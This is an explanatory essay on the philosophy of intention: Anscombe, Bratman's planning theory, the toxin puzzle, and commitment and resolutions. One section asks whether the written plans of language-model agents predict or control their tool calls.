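# Whether an agent's stated plans predict and control its later conduct

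## What it means for a stated plan to predict or to control conduct

A stated plan is what an agent says or writes that it will do. Suppose that on Monday a woman tells a colleague, "I'm going to drive to the archive on Friday." The colleague would like a lift, so he wants to know whether he can expect her to go, which is a question about prediction. He might also wonder whether her plan will cause her to go, or whether she would end up at the archive on Friday whatever she had decided on Monday. That is a question about control, and answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

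Philosophers of action have long argued about how intentions relate to actions, and psychologists have measured how often people do what they say they intend to. The same questions now arise for AI systems because many of them write a plan before starting a task.

### The statement, the intention and the act

The case involves the woman's statement, the intention behind it, and the drive itself. A person intends to do something when they have settled on doing it, whether or not they have told anyone.

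The chain can break on Monday, before any time has passed. She may be lying, perhaps to end the conversation. Or she may sincerely mistake liking the thought of a day in the archive for having decided to spend one there. There may also be no statement at all. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) allowed that someone can form an intention and never act on it, and that the intention may be complete while it remains "a purely interior thing". Holton, in *Anscombe II*, sets this passage beside her warning against looking for intentions only inside people's heads.

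She may change her mind between Monday and Friday. She stated her intention sincerely and accurately when she spoke, and on Friday she succeeds in doing what she then intends, which is to stay at home. Her colleague relied on an intention she no longer has.

The intention may also last until Friday but not be carried out, because the car breaks down or she forgets. Or she may set out for the archive and, out of habit, take the road to her office. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, calls this a slip, an error in performance by which an agent violates the intention that governs what she is doing. Some people foresee such failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful he is, doesn't believe that he will.

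Anscombe distinguished two ways in which "I'm going to do it" can be false: the speaker is lying, or the speaker doesn't carry out the intention. Either can happen without the other. A woman who lies on Monday about planning to drive to the archive may find on Friday that she needs a document there, and go. Another woman may sincerely intend to go but not get there because her car breaks down. So a match between words and deeds does not show that the speaker was honest, and an observer cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether she lied or didn't carry out a sincere intention.

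Some philosophers would object to treating intention as a separate item between the stated plan and the conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, which Michael Thompson and others developed from Anscombe's work, on which intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. English gives this some support, since people say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has set out. But a person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, and it is hard to say what he is now in the middle of doing. A harder case for the view is a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He still has the intention, but what he is supposedly in the middle of doing has become impossible. Defenders can reply that being "in progress" may require very little, though the less it requires, the more it resembles an ordinary state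 of intending. On either view, we can still sort failures by whether the person never meant to go, gave up the idea, or tried and didn't arrive.

### Expressing an intention and making a prediction

Anscombe began her book by contrasting "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention, with "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction. Most people find the difference obvious, but she thought that its obviousness explained nothing. Grammar doesn't explain it either, because the same sentence can express an intention or a prediction. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) works through her example of a student who announces, "I am going to fail this exam." The sentence was a prediction if, when asked why, he gives evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the course. It expressed an intention if he gives a reason for acting, such as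 wanting to annoy his parents.

The student might also give an answer that looks like evidence, such as "Because I always do what I want." Speaks points out that this is evidence only if the student already intends to fail, so the case does little to undermine the distinction. A harder problem is that the test relies on the difference between evidence and reasons for acting without explaining it. Anscombe saw the risk of explaining intentional action by reasons for acting and then reasons for acting by intentional action, and she spent much of the book trying to avoid that circle.

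She also draws the contrast by what counts as a mistake. A man goes round town buying what is on his shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man bought margarine. The shopper has made a mistake in performance, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would be an absurd way to put it right, because the mistake is in what he did. The detective has made a mistake in judgement and should correct his list. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, takes this story as his starting point.

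One event can involve both prediction and control. Suppose a woman plans to go to the archive on Friday, and her colleague writes in his diary, "She'll be at the archive on Friday." If she takes the road to her office by habit, he corrects the diary to match what she is doing, while she turns the car round to follow her plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attaches a condition to this contrast, which is that the failure must not come from a false belief about the means or about what is possible. If the archive moved last month and she drives to the old address, she has carried out her plan as she understood it, and her mistake is one of judgement after all. If she has changed her mind by Friday, she has made neither kind of mistake, because she no longer has the intention to measure her conduct against.

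Many philosophers explain the shopping story by saying that mental states have a "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit intentions. Frost thinks this idea is hopeless because it wrongly treats the two cases as mirror images. He argues that we assess a belief, which is a state, by whether it is true, but in the practical case we assess an action, which is an event, by whether it succeeds. Whether or not he is right, when someone fails to do what she sincerely said she would do, the fault may lie entirely in her action.

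Anscombe's contrast concerns the speaker. A woman who says "I'm going to drive to the archive" isn't forecasting her own behaviour from evidence, but her colleague can still forecast it, partly from what she said. The question of whether a stated plan predicts conduct is about the hearer's forecast.

### Predicting without controlling, and controlling without predicting

A stated plan predicts conduct if knowing it improves one's forecast of what the agent will do. A plan can match conduct without improving the forecast much. If a woman announces on Monday that she will drive to the archive on Friday, but has driven there every Friday for years, her colleague already expects her to go. A plan can also improve the forecast when the agent doesn't carry it out. If a man makes promises to pay on Friday only when he has run out of money, creditors who know this can infer from such a promise that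 he probably won't pay.

A plan controls conduct if it determines the action, so that a different plan would have led to a different action. Control here means this relation, not people's control over AI systems. A desire may be outweighed by other considerations. Michael Bratman's planning theory, the subject of the next section, holds that intentions are "conduct-controlling" in a way that desires are not.

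A stated plan can predict conduct without controlling it, as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The barometer's needle falls because the air pressure has fallen, and low pressure accompanies storms, but pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. Suppose a man who always takes the bus says on Monday that he'll take it on Friday, and he does. If habit produced both the remark and the ride, he would have taken the bus even if he had resolved to walk. His statement predicted his conduct, but his plan didn't cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a clearer case, in which someone intends to skip breakfast but skips it because he forgets about it, so his intention plays no causal role.

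In the opposite case, a plan controls conduct but is kept secret from the person trying to predict it. A man arranging a surprise party for his wife buys the food, invites the guests and gets her out of the house at the right hour because of a plan he has kept from her. If he had planned a trip to the coast, he would have acted differently. His wife has no stated plan from which to predict any of this, and if he tells her that he is working late, she will predict the wrong thing.

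A plan can cause a movement without guiding it, which philosophers call causal deviance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, the intention makes him nervous, and the nerves make him shake. He would not have shaken without the plan. But suppose he had planned to shake only his left hand. His nerves would still have shaken the rest of him, because the movement did not depend on the plan's content. The test of whether a plan controls an action should therefore be whether the action depends on what the plan says to do. This dependence may not be enough to define intentional action. Some philosophers think the problem of deviance is hopeless, and others appeal to a notion of guidance from outside the theory of action.

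In most of these cases, the intention controls the conduct, if anything does, and the words are only evidence of the intention. The shopping list, however, helps to determine what the man buys, because he consults it in the shop. If someone had changed "butter" to "margarine" before he left home, he might well have bought margarine. A written plan can affect an AI agent's actions in a similar way.

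### What counts as a stated plan for a language-model agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces everything the model writes. On each run, the model also computes, layer by layer, many intermediate numbers that researchers call its internal activations. Users never see these numbers, but someone with access to the inside of the model can record and change them.

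An agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act. The program includes in the model's input a list of available tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names the tool and specifies what it should do. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the task ends or the program stops it.

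Suppose a user asks an agent to repair software that is failing a test. The model may first write several paragraphs about possible causes. This text, which a model writes before its answer or action, is called its reasoning trace. In the trace or after it, the model may write a plan to read the failing test, correct the function that handles dates, and run all the tests again. It then makes tool calls that open the file, edit it, and run the tests.

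An agent generates its reasoning trace, its plans and its tool calls token by token, but only the tool calls affect anything outside the text. The agent's conduct consists of these calls and their effects. A stated plan is text that sets out what the agent will do, such as "I will correct the date function", whether it appears in the reasoning trace, a to-do file or a message to the user. Much of a trace consists of other material, such as guesses about the software ("The error is probably in the date function"). Self-written plans, which the agent produces itself, should be distinguished from instructed plans, which come from outside, as when the user supplies the steps.

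The statement and the act have clear counterparts in a language model, but the intention does not. A model asked Anscombe's question "Why?" will usually give a reason for acting. Because it learned to write from a vast amount of text in which people give such reasons, its answer is weak evidence that anything inside it had settled what it would do. Whether some pattern in the activations should be called an intention is an open question, but one can study how stated plans relate to conduct without answering it.

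The failures from the human case have rough parallels in models. The written plan may not reflect whatever in the computation determines the next tool call. The model may drop the plan and write another after it gets an error message. Or the call itself may go wrong and change the wrong file.

Control is harder to establish than prediction, because a log in which every tool call matches the plan does not show whether the plan influenced the calls. The plan can shape them directly, since its text is normally part of the model's input at every later step. (Some programs remove the reasoning trace before the next step, so a plan written only there cannot directly affect later calls.) But the user's request may have been enough to fix the calls whatever plan the model wrote, in which case the plan predicts the calls without controlling them. A course of action might also form in the model's activations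 and never appear in writing, since the activations for earlier text remain available while the model produces later text. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an intervention, such as changing one line of the plan and nothing else to see whether the tool calls change.

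## The planning theory, on which intentions control conduct and desires only influence it

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, began from the observation that people are planning creatures, who often settle what to do well in advance. Bratman (1987) developed the theory in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He argued against the desire-belief model, on which an intention consists only of certain desires and beliefs. Suppose a man raises his arm to signal for a cab. On this model, he counts as intending to signal because he wants a cab to stop, believes that raising his arm will stop one, and raises it because of that desire and belief.

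Bratman started from intentions for the future rather than from actions already under way, as Anscombe did, where the model is more tempting. A man who intends on Thursday to fly home on Sunday may not yet be doing anything about it, so his desires and beliefs have no action to explain. This raises the question of what the intention does for him until then.

### Why people settle things in advance

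Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asked why we plan ahead instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One answer is that thinking takes time and effort, and we often have little of either to spare when we have to act. Someone who chooses a flight on Thursday, with the timetable in front of him, lets that thinking shape what he does on Sunday, when he will be packing.

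The other reason for planning is coordination. The man has to leave his hotel in time for the flight, and his wife has to know which plane to meet. If he left the question open until Sunday evening, neither of them could arrange anything around it. On Thursday he can leave some details open, such as how he will get to the airport, but his plan has to settle enough for other plans to depend on it. Even if he could think instantly and effortlessly, which would remove the first reason for planning, his wife would still need to know about the plane.

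### Conduct-controlling attitudes and potential influencers

Intentions can play this role only if they produce action when the time comes. Bratman's 1987 book divides the commitment in an intention into two sides. The reasoning-centred side, which the next section covers, concerns how a settled plan resists reconsideration and rules out conflicting options. The volitional side concerns action. An intention is a "conduct-controlling" attitude, while a desire is only a "potential influencer" of action. If an intention lasts until the time of action and nothing interferes, the agent does what she intends or at least tries to.

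Bratman gives the example of planning to take a cab at six o'clock. If he sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. Suppose he also wants a drink in the hotel bar at six. He may see that it is six and that the bar is open, and still not go, because he wants other things more.

The claim that intentions control conduct distinguishes them from desires, though it can look empty because a defender can explain any failure to do what one intended as a change of mind or the result of interference. If a man who had planned to take a cab to the bar at six saw the time, had a cab in front of him and stayed in his chair, we would want to know what had gone wrong. If he had only wanted to go, his staying put would need no such explanation. Only studies of conduct can show how often people's intentions last or how often something gets in the way.

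This sort of control differs from compulsion. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses a woman who handcuffs herself to the stove so that she won't answer the door. The handcuffs determine what she does as surely as any intention could, but she may still long to open the door and struggle to get free. A woman who intends to stay put has an attitude in favour of staying. She can also change her mind and go to the door.

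A defender of the desire-belief model could accept all this and say that the agent's strongest desire controls conduct, and that "intention" is just our name for that desire. To test this proposal, we need a case in which no desire is strongest.

### Two equally good routes

Suppose a woman in Palo Alto is going to drive to San Francisco on Friday. She can take Highway 280 or Highway 101 and finds them equally attractive. On Monday, someone who knew everything she wanted and believed could only guess which road she would take. Staying home because she has no reason to prefer one road would be silly, so she decides on 280, and on Friday she takes it.

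Neither the roads nor what she likes about them changed on Monday. Yet she is on 280 because she decided to take it, and she would have been on 101 if she had decided on that instead. Her plan therefore controls which road she takes. It also makes her choice much easier to predict. Before she decides, a friend who knows all her desires can give 280 a probability of one half. Once she sincerely tells him she is taking 280, he can be much more confident, and if he lives beside that road he can ask for a lift. Picking him up will give her a further reason to take 280, but he could ask only because she had already decided.

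Bratman counted such choices as one sign that plans guide conduct in ways ordinary desires and beliefs do not. Some matter far more than a choice of road. Verbeek, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, imagines someone who could devote himself to learning the piano or to studying philosophy. Both are worth doing, and there may be no fact about which is worth more. He has to pick one, and his choice may shape years of his life.

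A defender of the desire-belief model can reply that the woman's desires are no longer tied once she has decided. On Robert Audi's account, as Mintoff describes it, a person intends to do something when she believes she is likely to do it and wants to do it more than anything else. So perhaps the woman came to want 280 more when she decided on it. But this new desire appears because she decides, not because of anything she has noticed about the road, and it makes her take 280 on Friday, so it looks much like an intention. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, thinks that intention can still be reduced to desire and belief, and a later section discusses his argument.

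The routes also raise the old problem of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, argues that bringing plans into practical reasoning, as Bratman does, fails to solve it. The woman's intention to take 280 can't explain why she settled on 280, since she didn't have the intention until she had settled. But it does explain why she drove that way on Friday after picking 280 on Monday, and that is enough for the contrast with desire.

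### The video-game argument

Bratman rejects what he calls the Simple View, that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do exactly that, though this might seem to follow if intentions control conduct. His argument depends on a demand for consistency that he thinks applies to intentions but not to desires. A man who knows he can't both play basketball and finish writing a paper today can rationally want to do both, but he would be irrational to intend both. His intentions would not be what Bratman calls "strongly consistent", because they couldn't all fit into one plan that is possible given his beliefs. Intentions must meet this demand because plans are for coordination, and nobody can coordinate anything around a plan that its owner believes to be impossible.

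The argument uses three versions of a game. In the first, a player guides a "missile" towards a target on a screen. The game is hard and she doubts that she will succeed, but she is skilled, and she hits the target in just the way she was trying to. She has surely hit it intentionally. The Simple View implies that she intended to hit it, which causes no difficulty in this version.

In the second version, she plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She hits target 1 and misses target 2. She hit target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View she intended to hit it. But she was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so if she intended to hit target 1, she also intended to hit target 2.

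In the third version, she knows that the two machines are linked so that both shut down if both targets are about to be hit. She can therefore hit either target but never both. There is a reward for hitting either one, and she decides that it is still worth playing both games. This can be sensible if, for example, each shot has an independent one-in-four chance of being on course. Playing one game would then give her a 25 per cent chance of the reward. Playing both would give her a 37.5 per cent chance that exactly one shot is on course, and a 6.25 per cent chance that both are and the machines shut down. She plays both and hits target 1.

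The argument then runs as follows:

1. She hit target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she intended to hit target 1.
3. Her attitude to target 2 was the same, so she also intended to hit target 2.
4. She knew that she couldn't hit both, so it would have been irrational to have both intentions.
5. She was not irrational, because trying for both was a sensible way to play.

Steps 1 to 4 imply that she would be irrational if the Simple View were true, but according to step 5 she is not. Bratman concludes that she did not intend to hit either target, although she hit one of them intentionally.

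Bratman considers several objections to this. One is that only intentions for the future need to be consistent, and hers are about the present. He replies that her intentions for the games may be part of a plan for the whole day, and that we don't excuse inconsistent beliefs because they are about the present. Another objection is that the reward gives her a good enough reason to have inconsistent intentions. But to have her best chance of the reward, she needs only to try for each target, without flatly intending to hit it.

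The objection he works hardest to answer is that she intentionally hit *one of the two targets*, and that this is all she intended to do. He agrees that this would be true in some similar cases. Suppose a shooter has one gun and is only skilled enough to fire in the general direction of two targets that are close together. If the shooter hits target 1, he has intentionally hit one of the two targets, but he has not intentionally hit target 1. The player is different because she steers one missile by watching target 1 and the other by watching target 2, and she stops trying to hit target 1 when she sees that she has hit that particular target.

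Perhaps she intends to try for each target, or to hit each if she can. Bratman says that hitting target 1 is within the "motivational potential" of her intention, meaning that she can hit it intentionally while carrying out that intention. He admits that this phrase only stands in for an explanation that a full theory would have to give.

The player wants to hit target 1, and that desire shapes what her hand does from moment to moment. Someone watching her closely would find it hard to tell her apart from a player who intended to hit it. But an intention to hit target 1 would have to fit with her other plans, so she would have to rule out hitting target 2, and she doesn't. She isn't guided by desire alone, since she also intends to try to hit target 1, but she doesn't intend to hit it.

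The player can sincerely say that she will try for target 1 and try for target 2. If she said that she was going to hit both, her hearers would have reason to think she was confused or boasting. Similarly, a colleague can rely much less on "I'll try to get to the archive on Friday" than on "I'm going to the archive on Friday".

The demand for consistency has critics. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein, 2016) starts from an author who believes each statement in her book but also sensibly believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Goldstein argues that a rational agent's intentions can fail to combine in a similar way. For example, a woman with forty errands this month might intend to do each one while being sure that she won't get through them all. Bratman (2016) himself later allowed that pursuing one's ends through inconsistent intentions can sometimes seem better, and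 asked why consistency should be a norm of rationality for plans at all. Even if Goldstein is right, the argument about the games may still hold, because the player would have to plan for two things that she knows exclude each other, while the woman can plan for any two of her errands together.

Some intentional actions may also involve no intention. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you catch it, you catch it intentionally, but Bratman was unsure whether you intended anything. If such actions exist, intentions control a large part of conduct but not all of it.

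### Whether planning to do something gives a reason to do it

The woman who decided on 280 takes 280, and it seems right that she should. But if her decision gave her a reason to take it, people could create reasons just by making up their minds. Bratman raised this problem in his 1987 book, and philosophers call it the bootstrapping objection. John Broome, whom Verbeek quotes, asks, "How could you create a reason for yourself out of nothing?" If she had no more reason to take 280 than 101, and deciding gave her one, then 280 would become the road she ought to take. The problem is clearer with evil plans, since a man who decides to poison his rich uncle for the inheritance doesn't thereby acquire a reason to buy poison.

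Bratman replies that intentions give an agent "framework reasons", which shape her further thinking by giving her problems to solve and removing some options from consideration. These reasons don't count in favour of an action as her desires and beliefs do. Any rational force they have comes from the fact that the practice of planning helps people to get what they rationally want. It makes sense for the woman on her way to 280 to carry on, even if she doesn't think that 280 has become the better road, because reopening the question would take effort and gain her nothing.

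Others think even this concedes too much to intentions. Verbeek describes a "myth theory", defended by Joseph Raz, on which an intention merely reflects reasons the agent already had, so counting it as a further reason would count those reasons twice. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, would give intentions a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality and return the main role to actions. Verbeek himself argues instead that people often create reasons by forming intentions.

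I think the piano case is the best evidence that something changes when a person decides, because practising scales every day makes little sense for someone who hasn't taken up the piano. Raz can reply that there was always a conditional reason, namely that if you take up the piano, you should practise. This explains the scales without assuming that the intention creates a reason. It also explains the uncle case, since there is no good reason of the form "if you plan to poison your uncle, buy poison". Bratman's reply works about as well for that case, because planning can be useful overall even if some plans aren't worth carrying out.

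The bootstrapping objection is a reason to be careful about relying on an announced plan. When a woman says that she is going to the archive on Friday, her decision does not show that she has good reason to go, and it may not add to the reasons she has. A colleague who relies on her plan is relying on the original reasons still holding, or on her not reopening the question. If she has promised him a lift, the promise gives her a new reason to go, so he would do well to notice whether she has made a promise or only told him her plan. Hinchman, in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), asks how giving other people one's word is like and unlike having a commitment of one's own to give.

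### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which an agent seems unable to get round the need for reasons by simply resolving to act and letting the intention take control. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and the money will be in your account, or not, hours before the time for drinking.

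You would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day to get a million dollars. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon drinking it can't get you anything, so you will have a strong reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. Planning to form the intention and drop it in the morning won't work, because someone who plans to drop it doesn't have the intention. The billionaire's contract rules out hypnosis and side arrangements such as hiring a gunman to shoot you if you don't drink. Kavka doubts that gritting your teeth at midnight and muttering "I will drink that toxin" will produce the intention.

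Kavka explains this by treating intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. You have a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and only reasons to drink can support the intention. He compares this with belief. Evidence constrains what we believe, so a person can't believe something because of a reward for believing it, and reasons for action similarly constrain what we intend. He qualifies the claim, saying that you cannot intend to act without a reason "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act".

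The puzzle is awkward for the planning theory because Bratman recommends habits of sticking to plans on the ground that they benefit the agent. Edward McClennen argued that the habit is beneficial in this case too. A "resolute" chooser, who sticks to a plan once she has formed it, can form the intention at midnight, collect the money and drink the toxin, so she does better than someone who would reconsider. McClennen saw this as another coordination problem, between the person tonight and the same person tomorrow.

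Bratman did not go that far. He holds that a habit of sticking to plans can make it reasonable to carry on in ordinary cases, where it is unclear whether reconsidering is worth the trouble. But he thinks you must reconsider when it is obvious that you would do better to abandon the plan and you have no special reason to distrust your judgement. Otherwise you would be obeying a rule that you accept only for its good results, even though you can see that breaking it would have better ones, which is what J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of doing. In the afternoon it will be obvious that you shouldn't drink, and a clear-headed person knows this at midnight, so they can't form the intention to drink.

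On Bratman's view, we can rely on a sincere plan through small changes and mild second thoughts, but not once dropping it is plainly better for the person who made it. Some social pressure still favors keeping plans. If you and I plan to have lunch and I know that you seldom reconsider such plans, I will be more willing to make them with you and to go out of my way to keep them. So people have an interest in being fairly steady and in others knowing that they are.

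He suspected that the answer might be different for a machine. Someone designing an artificial planner can ask which strategies of reconsideration work best in the long run and build those in, even if they require drinking the toxin. The designer justifies the strategy and the machine follows it, so nobody has to defend the strategy while also seeing an overwhelming case for an exception. If such a machine announced a plan, others could rely on the machine to carry it out even after the plan had stopped being worthwhile. His 1992 conjecture was about planners whose designers specify such strategies directly, whereas developers of language models mostly shape the models' habits by training.

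In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defended commitment more strongly than Bratman did. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises his principles, it is rational to intend an action only if one can expect that it will be rational to do it. Gauthier agrees with Kavka on this, but differs over when acting on an intention is rational. His test is whether carrying out the intention leaves one's life better than if one had never formed it. Drinking the toxin passes, because a million dollars with a day's illness is better than neither. It should then be rational to drink, and so possible for a rational person to intend to drink.

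Gauthier's test separates assurances from many threats. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to sell everything at a loss if a rival opens across the street, and the rival opens anyway. A price war would leave the shopkeeper worse off than if he had never made the threat, so by Gauthier's test he shouldn't start one. The rival can work this out in advance and ignore the threat. A hearer who thinks a speaker reasons as Gauthier recommends should therefore believe an assurance that leaves the speaker better off overall, and doubt a threat that would leave the speaker worse off overall if carried out.

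Parfit (2001) objected that the test lets past benefits justify present disasters. Suppose a man has become disposed to ignore threats, and this once saved his life. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. Ignoring the threat will kill him, but the disposition has already done him more good than it will now do harm, so on Gauthier's view he should keep the coconut and die, which few people will accept. Parfit granted that the view has some appeal for promises, where a person who has gained from being trusted may think it rational to keep his word.

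Mintoff approaches the problem through cases in which forming the intention looks easy. In one, which he takes from Howard Sobel, someone offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. You keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. A rational person could seemingly form this intention, and Mintoff adds that, because rational people don't intend to do irrational things, handing over the pencil must have become rational. Kavka's qualification may cover the pencil case, since the only reason against handing it over is the slight bother. Mintoff's other case, in which a man pays you thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the ten weeks he will be away, is harder to dismiss.

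Mintoff asks how the intention could make the mowing rational. It might remove your alternatives, as the handcuffs did for the woman at the stove, but then it is hardly an intention. It might change your preferences indirectly, for instance if you want to be known as someone who sticks to things. He argues that both kinds of explanation fail, and he rejects the reduction of intentions to desires on separate grounds. That leaves Gauthier's view that intentions give reasons of their own, which Mintoff concludes we have reason to examine closely. Because he argues by elimination, his case is only as strong as the case against each rival. It also doesn't explain how an intention could give a reason, and Sobel thought such reasons would have to appear by magic.

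The man with the lawn has to decide whether to pay you in advance. If Bratman is right, he should ask what will make mowing worth your while once you have the thirty dollars, such as your reputation or the prospect of more work. If nothing will, and you can see this, he should doubt that you intend to mow even if you agree to. If you reason as Gauthier recommends, he can rely on you as long as you are better off with the whole bargain than without it. But if the grass grows so fast that you wish you had never agreed, Gauthier's test gives you no reason to finish the job.

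## Commitment as a pattern of later reasoning

When a man decides on Thursday to fly home on Sunday, his intention affects how he thinks before Sunday as well as what he does that day. On Bratman's view, as Alonso explains in *Intending, Settling, and Relying* (2017), the intention settles the matter in his mind, so he can treat it as fixed while he thinks about other things. Some of this commitment's effect on his reasoning shows by Friday, which gives other people early evidence of whether he meant what he said.

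### The flight home on Sunday

Once the man in Bratman's example has decided to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, he treats the question as settled unless a relevant belief or desire changes. He doesn't reconsider Monday every time he thinks about the weekend. Bratman calls this resistance to reopening a question the inertia of an intention. Desires needn't have this inertia, so a man who merely wants to fly home on Sunday may weigh the matter on Thursday, Friday and Saturday without his desire being defective.

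Having decided to fly, he must also work out how to get from his hotel to the airport, though he needn't do so on Thursday. Bratman holds that a person's plans should, at any given time, contain as much detail about means as the person believes he needs by then. He calls this demand means-end coherence. If the man knows that the airport bus takes reservations only until noon on Saturday, then by noon he should have booked a seat or settled on some other way of getting there.

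He could take the afternoon limo, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon and can't do both. He therefore rules out the limo without comparing its price or comfort with the alternatives. Bratman says that prior plans act as a "filter of admissibility" on the options a person considers. A cab or a bus after the meeting would pass through the filter, so the man still chooses between those two on the basis of his desires and beliefs, weighing the speed and convenience of each against its cost.

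His wife can use this pattern to judge how far to rely on him. If he has looked up the buses and turned down a dinner near the hotel on Sunday evening, she has better evidence that he is coming than his announcement alone gave her. If he has accepted the dinner, she should ask whether he changed his mind, forgot about the flight, or never decided to take it.

### Whether the reasoning is enough for commitment

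Suppose the man does all this reasoning but stays in his chair on Sunday evening, although nothing is stopping him and he hasn't changed his mind. It would be odd to call him committed to flying home. There would also be little point in ruling out the limo for the sake of a meeting his plan would never get him to attend.

It is also hard to describe this reasoning without assuming that intentions control some of what the agent does. When he works out how to reach the airport, he normally forms another intention, such as to book a cab, and if he books one, that intention has controlled his action. If none of his intentions ever moved him to act, his planning would resemble the thoughts of someone following another person's chess game.

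An intention that controls conduct without shaping later reasoning wouldn't be enough either. A man might have an intention that would get him on the plane if he were free on Sunday evening, but keep accepting invitations for that evening and never think about how to reach the airport. His wife couldn't rely on him much when making her own plans. The planning theory therefore needs both sides of commitment.

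Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, accepts both but argues that together they still fall short of what people ordinarily mean by commitment. He describes someone doodling in a coffee shop for no reason, who intends to doodle and would go back to it after a brief interruption. When a pleasant neighbour comes in, the doodler stops to talk, and almost any other reason to stop would also have stopped him.

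Alonso then changes the story so that the neighbour is obnoxious. The doodler now sees that he may avoid an unpleasant conversation by keeping his head down. When his spouse suggests leaving to run an errand, he asks to stay a little longer, though he would have agreed at once when he was doodling for no reason. Alonso concludes that an intention by itself tends to last while other things stay equal, but survives new reasons to do something else only when the agent endorses reasons for it. On his view, a commitment is an intention together with such endorsed reasons, and it is stronger when the agent sees those reasons as stronger.

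He applies this to two students who plan to go to law school. Claire wants to defend vulnerable people, while Harold thinks it would be nice to follow a family tradition. Both have taken the right courses and attended the right events. Then each is invited to spend the summer at a favourite holiday spot, when they need to prepare for the entrance exam. Claire declines, but Harold accepts and gives up on law school. An observer who knew only their stated plans and past conduct would have thought them about equally likely to apply. Knowing their reasons as well would have given the observer more confidence in Claire.

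Alonso holds that endorsing a reason is not sufficient for commitment, because someone can judge that she has decisive reason to do something and still not form an intention to do it. He therefore rejects Christine Korsgaard's account, on which endorsement is sufficient.

Bratman would probably resist part of Alonso's argument. He holds that an intention resists reconsideration to some extent even when new information comes in, whereas Alonso holds that an intention by itself need last only while nothing relevant changes. The idle doodler may give up so easily because nothing depends on his doodling and he loses nothing by changing his mind. A woman who picked Highway 280 over 101 for no reason won't switch to a slightly clearer road once a friend is waiting for her beside 280. Alonso can reply that the waiting friend has given her a reason, which turns her intention into a commitment. On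 either account, it helps a listener to know why the speaker made a plan and what she has since arranged around it.

### Resolutions and temptation

Some reasons to change a plan are predictable and bad. A smoker who quits on Sunday knows that she will want a cigarette at Friday's party. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), argues that temptation often changes a person's judgement as well as creating a strong desire, so that at the party she sincerely thinks it would be best to smoke one last time. Ordinary inertia may not protect her plan, because a change in belief normally leads people to reconsider.

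Holton thinks that people deal with this by making resolutions, which are intentions meant to stand firm against such changes. Liberman explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions. The smoker intends not to smoke, and she has a second-order intention not to let temptation deflect her from the first. She gets through the party by not reopening the question. If she reopened it with the cigarette in front of her, she would probably decide to smoke.

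*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) examines how it can be rational for the smoker to refuse a cigarette when she now judges that she should have one. Holton answers that her resolution gives her a reason to avoid reconsidering. The paper proposes that she should also attend to her disagreement with her past judgement. On Sunday she thought that she shouldn't smoke on Friday, and she can treat that view somewhat as she would treat the view of another person who disagreed with her. Bratman's exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgement also leaves room for such cases, since a craving for nicotine seems to be a reason of that kind.

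Liberman objects that Holton's account doesn't stop temptation from spreading. If craving can lead the smoker to believe that one cigarette would be fine, it might also lead her to believe that she can set her resolution aside this once. A third intention to protect the second would face the same difficulty. But Ferrero (2012), reviewing the book, notes that Holton also gives a role to willpower, which takes active effort. This helps explain how the smoker might resist, but it makes her resolution only as reliable as her capacity to make that effort.

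Holton also separates people who break resolutions from people who merely act against their better judgement. *What in the world is weakness of will?* describes a smoker who admits that it isn't best for her to go on smoking but doesn't plan to quit. On Holton's view, she isn't weak-willed when she lights up, because she hasn't broken a resolution. If she says "I really ought to stop", she is expressing a judgement about what is best without stating a plan.

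### Keeping a goal until it is achieved or impossible

In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the planning theory into a design for an artificial agent. Their work helped start research on belief-desire-intention (BDI) software, in which a program stores its intentions separately from its information about the world and from its goals. The programmer has to specify exactly when such a program may drop a goal.

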